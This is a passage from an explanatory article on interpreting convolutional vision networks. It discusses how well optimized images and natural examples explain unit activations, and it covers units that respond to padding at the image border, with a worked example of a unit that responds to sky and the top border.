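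Experiments with people also suggest that optimized images have limited value. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) found that optimized images helped people predict a unit's activations, but natural examples helped more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found the same for every model it tested, including one trained to resist adversarial changes to its input, which had been expected to produce clearer optimized images.

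*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) asked people which of two square patches, each covering part of a photograph, would change a unit's activation more. They were right 68% of the time with optimized images and 60% with no visual aid. The study found no evidence that optimized images worked better than simpler aids. The task also assumes that a patch can cover the cause of the activation, but no patch would change the toy unit's response at the left border.

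Natural examples don't solve this problem. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that they are limited by what the dataset covers, but a larger dataset would not help here because the network adds the same padding to every photograph. *VITAL* (2025) tries to make optimized images more realistic by matching each channel's distribution of activations to that of real images. But this distribution doesn't record where each value occurs, so a more realistic image could still fail to reveal a border response.

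*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a more promising approach, which builds test images from a proposed description of a unit and measures whether the unit responds as predicted. To detect border units, the test would need to vary both the position of the content in the images and the padding. A simpler first step is to average a unit's feature maps over many photographs, which shows where in the frame it responds. Alsallakh and colleagues first saw the lines in the traffic-light detector this way.

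### A unit that responds to sky and the top border

In that detector, the unit that responded more strongly to the top half of road scenes also had border lines in its average map, so the same unit can respond to both content and the border.

Suppose a unit's top-activating examples all show sky along the upper edge of a photograph. Let S be 1 where the unit's kernel covers sky and 0 elsewhere, and let B be 1 at the top border and 0 elsewhere. At least four rules for the unit's activation fit these examples.

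| Rule for the output | Sky at the top border | Ground at the top border | Sky lower down |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (sky) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B (border) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S + B (either) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| S + B − 1, then ReLU (both together) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sky at the top border gives the highest output under every rule, so the examples with the highest output can't show which rule the unit follows. Comparing pictures with and without sky at the top isn't enough either, because three of the four rules give a higher output with sky. The other two columns do distinguish the rules, and ordinary photographs can supply both, because many show sky well below the border and some show only ground. The researcher has to examine the whole feature map, including places where the unit responds weakly or not at all.

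Suppose a unit responds to sky only at the top of the image. It might be combining sky with a border signal, or it might be responding to the deeper blue often found high in the sky. To find out, we could take a larger photograph and compute the unit's output with real sky above the patch instead of padding. The response will disappear if it depended on the padding and stay if the unit was responding to the sky itself. Reflect padding is easier than finding a larger photograph, but the mirrored content may create its own border signal.

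These tests identify the rule but not how it arose. We could retrain the network on upside-down photographs and look for units that combine sky with the bottom border. If they appeared, the photographs would have determined which border goes with sky, and the padding would have supplied the border signal. The unit would then be both an architectural byproduct and a learned feature of scenes. Stable Diffusion seems to have learned a similar link, since it generated sky below strips of zeros inserted into its feature maps.

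A unit's name should reflect how it combines sky and the border. If the unit responds only when both are present, it detects "sky at the top of the picture", which is one coherent feature. A unit that responds to either one alone is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Calling the unit in our example a sky detector would leave out the border's role.

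### Comparison with biological vision

No published experiment seems to have looked for a biological counterpart to border units, but there are reasons to doubt that one exists. A convolutional unit needs an outside cue, such as padding, to tell one place from another. The brain does not pad its input with zeros, and different cells in the early visual system cover different parts of the visual field, so which cell is active already indicates where something is.

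This is a good reason to doubt that any biological cell detects padding. It doesn't rule out cells that respond differently near the limits of the visual field, which might be a loose parallel. There is no direct evidence about bands either. *Weight Banding* compares the stripes to muscle tissue under a microscope, but only to show how different the layer looks from others.

For some other features, the link to biology is better supported. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes that curve detectors were found in the visual cortex of animals before they were found in artificial networks. Olah and colleagues report that some neuroscientists consider high-low frequency detectors a candidate for a feature predicted from artificial networks and then found in the brain. They argue that a successful prediction would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Border units would be a poor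 basis for such a prediction unless they also formed in networks without zero padding.
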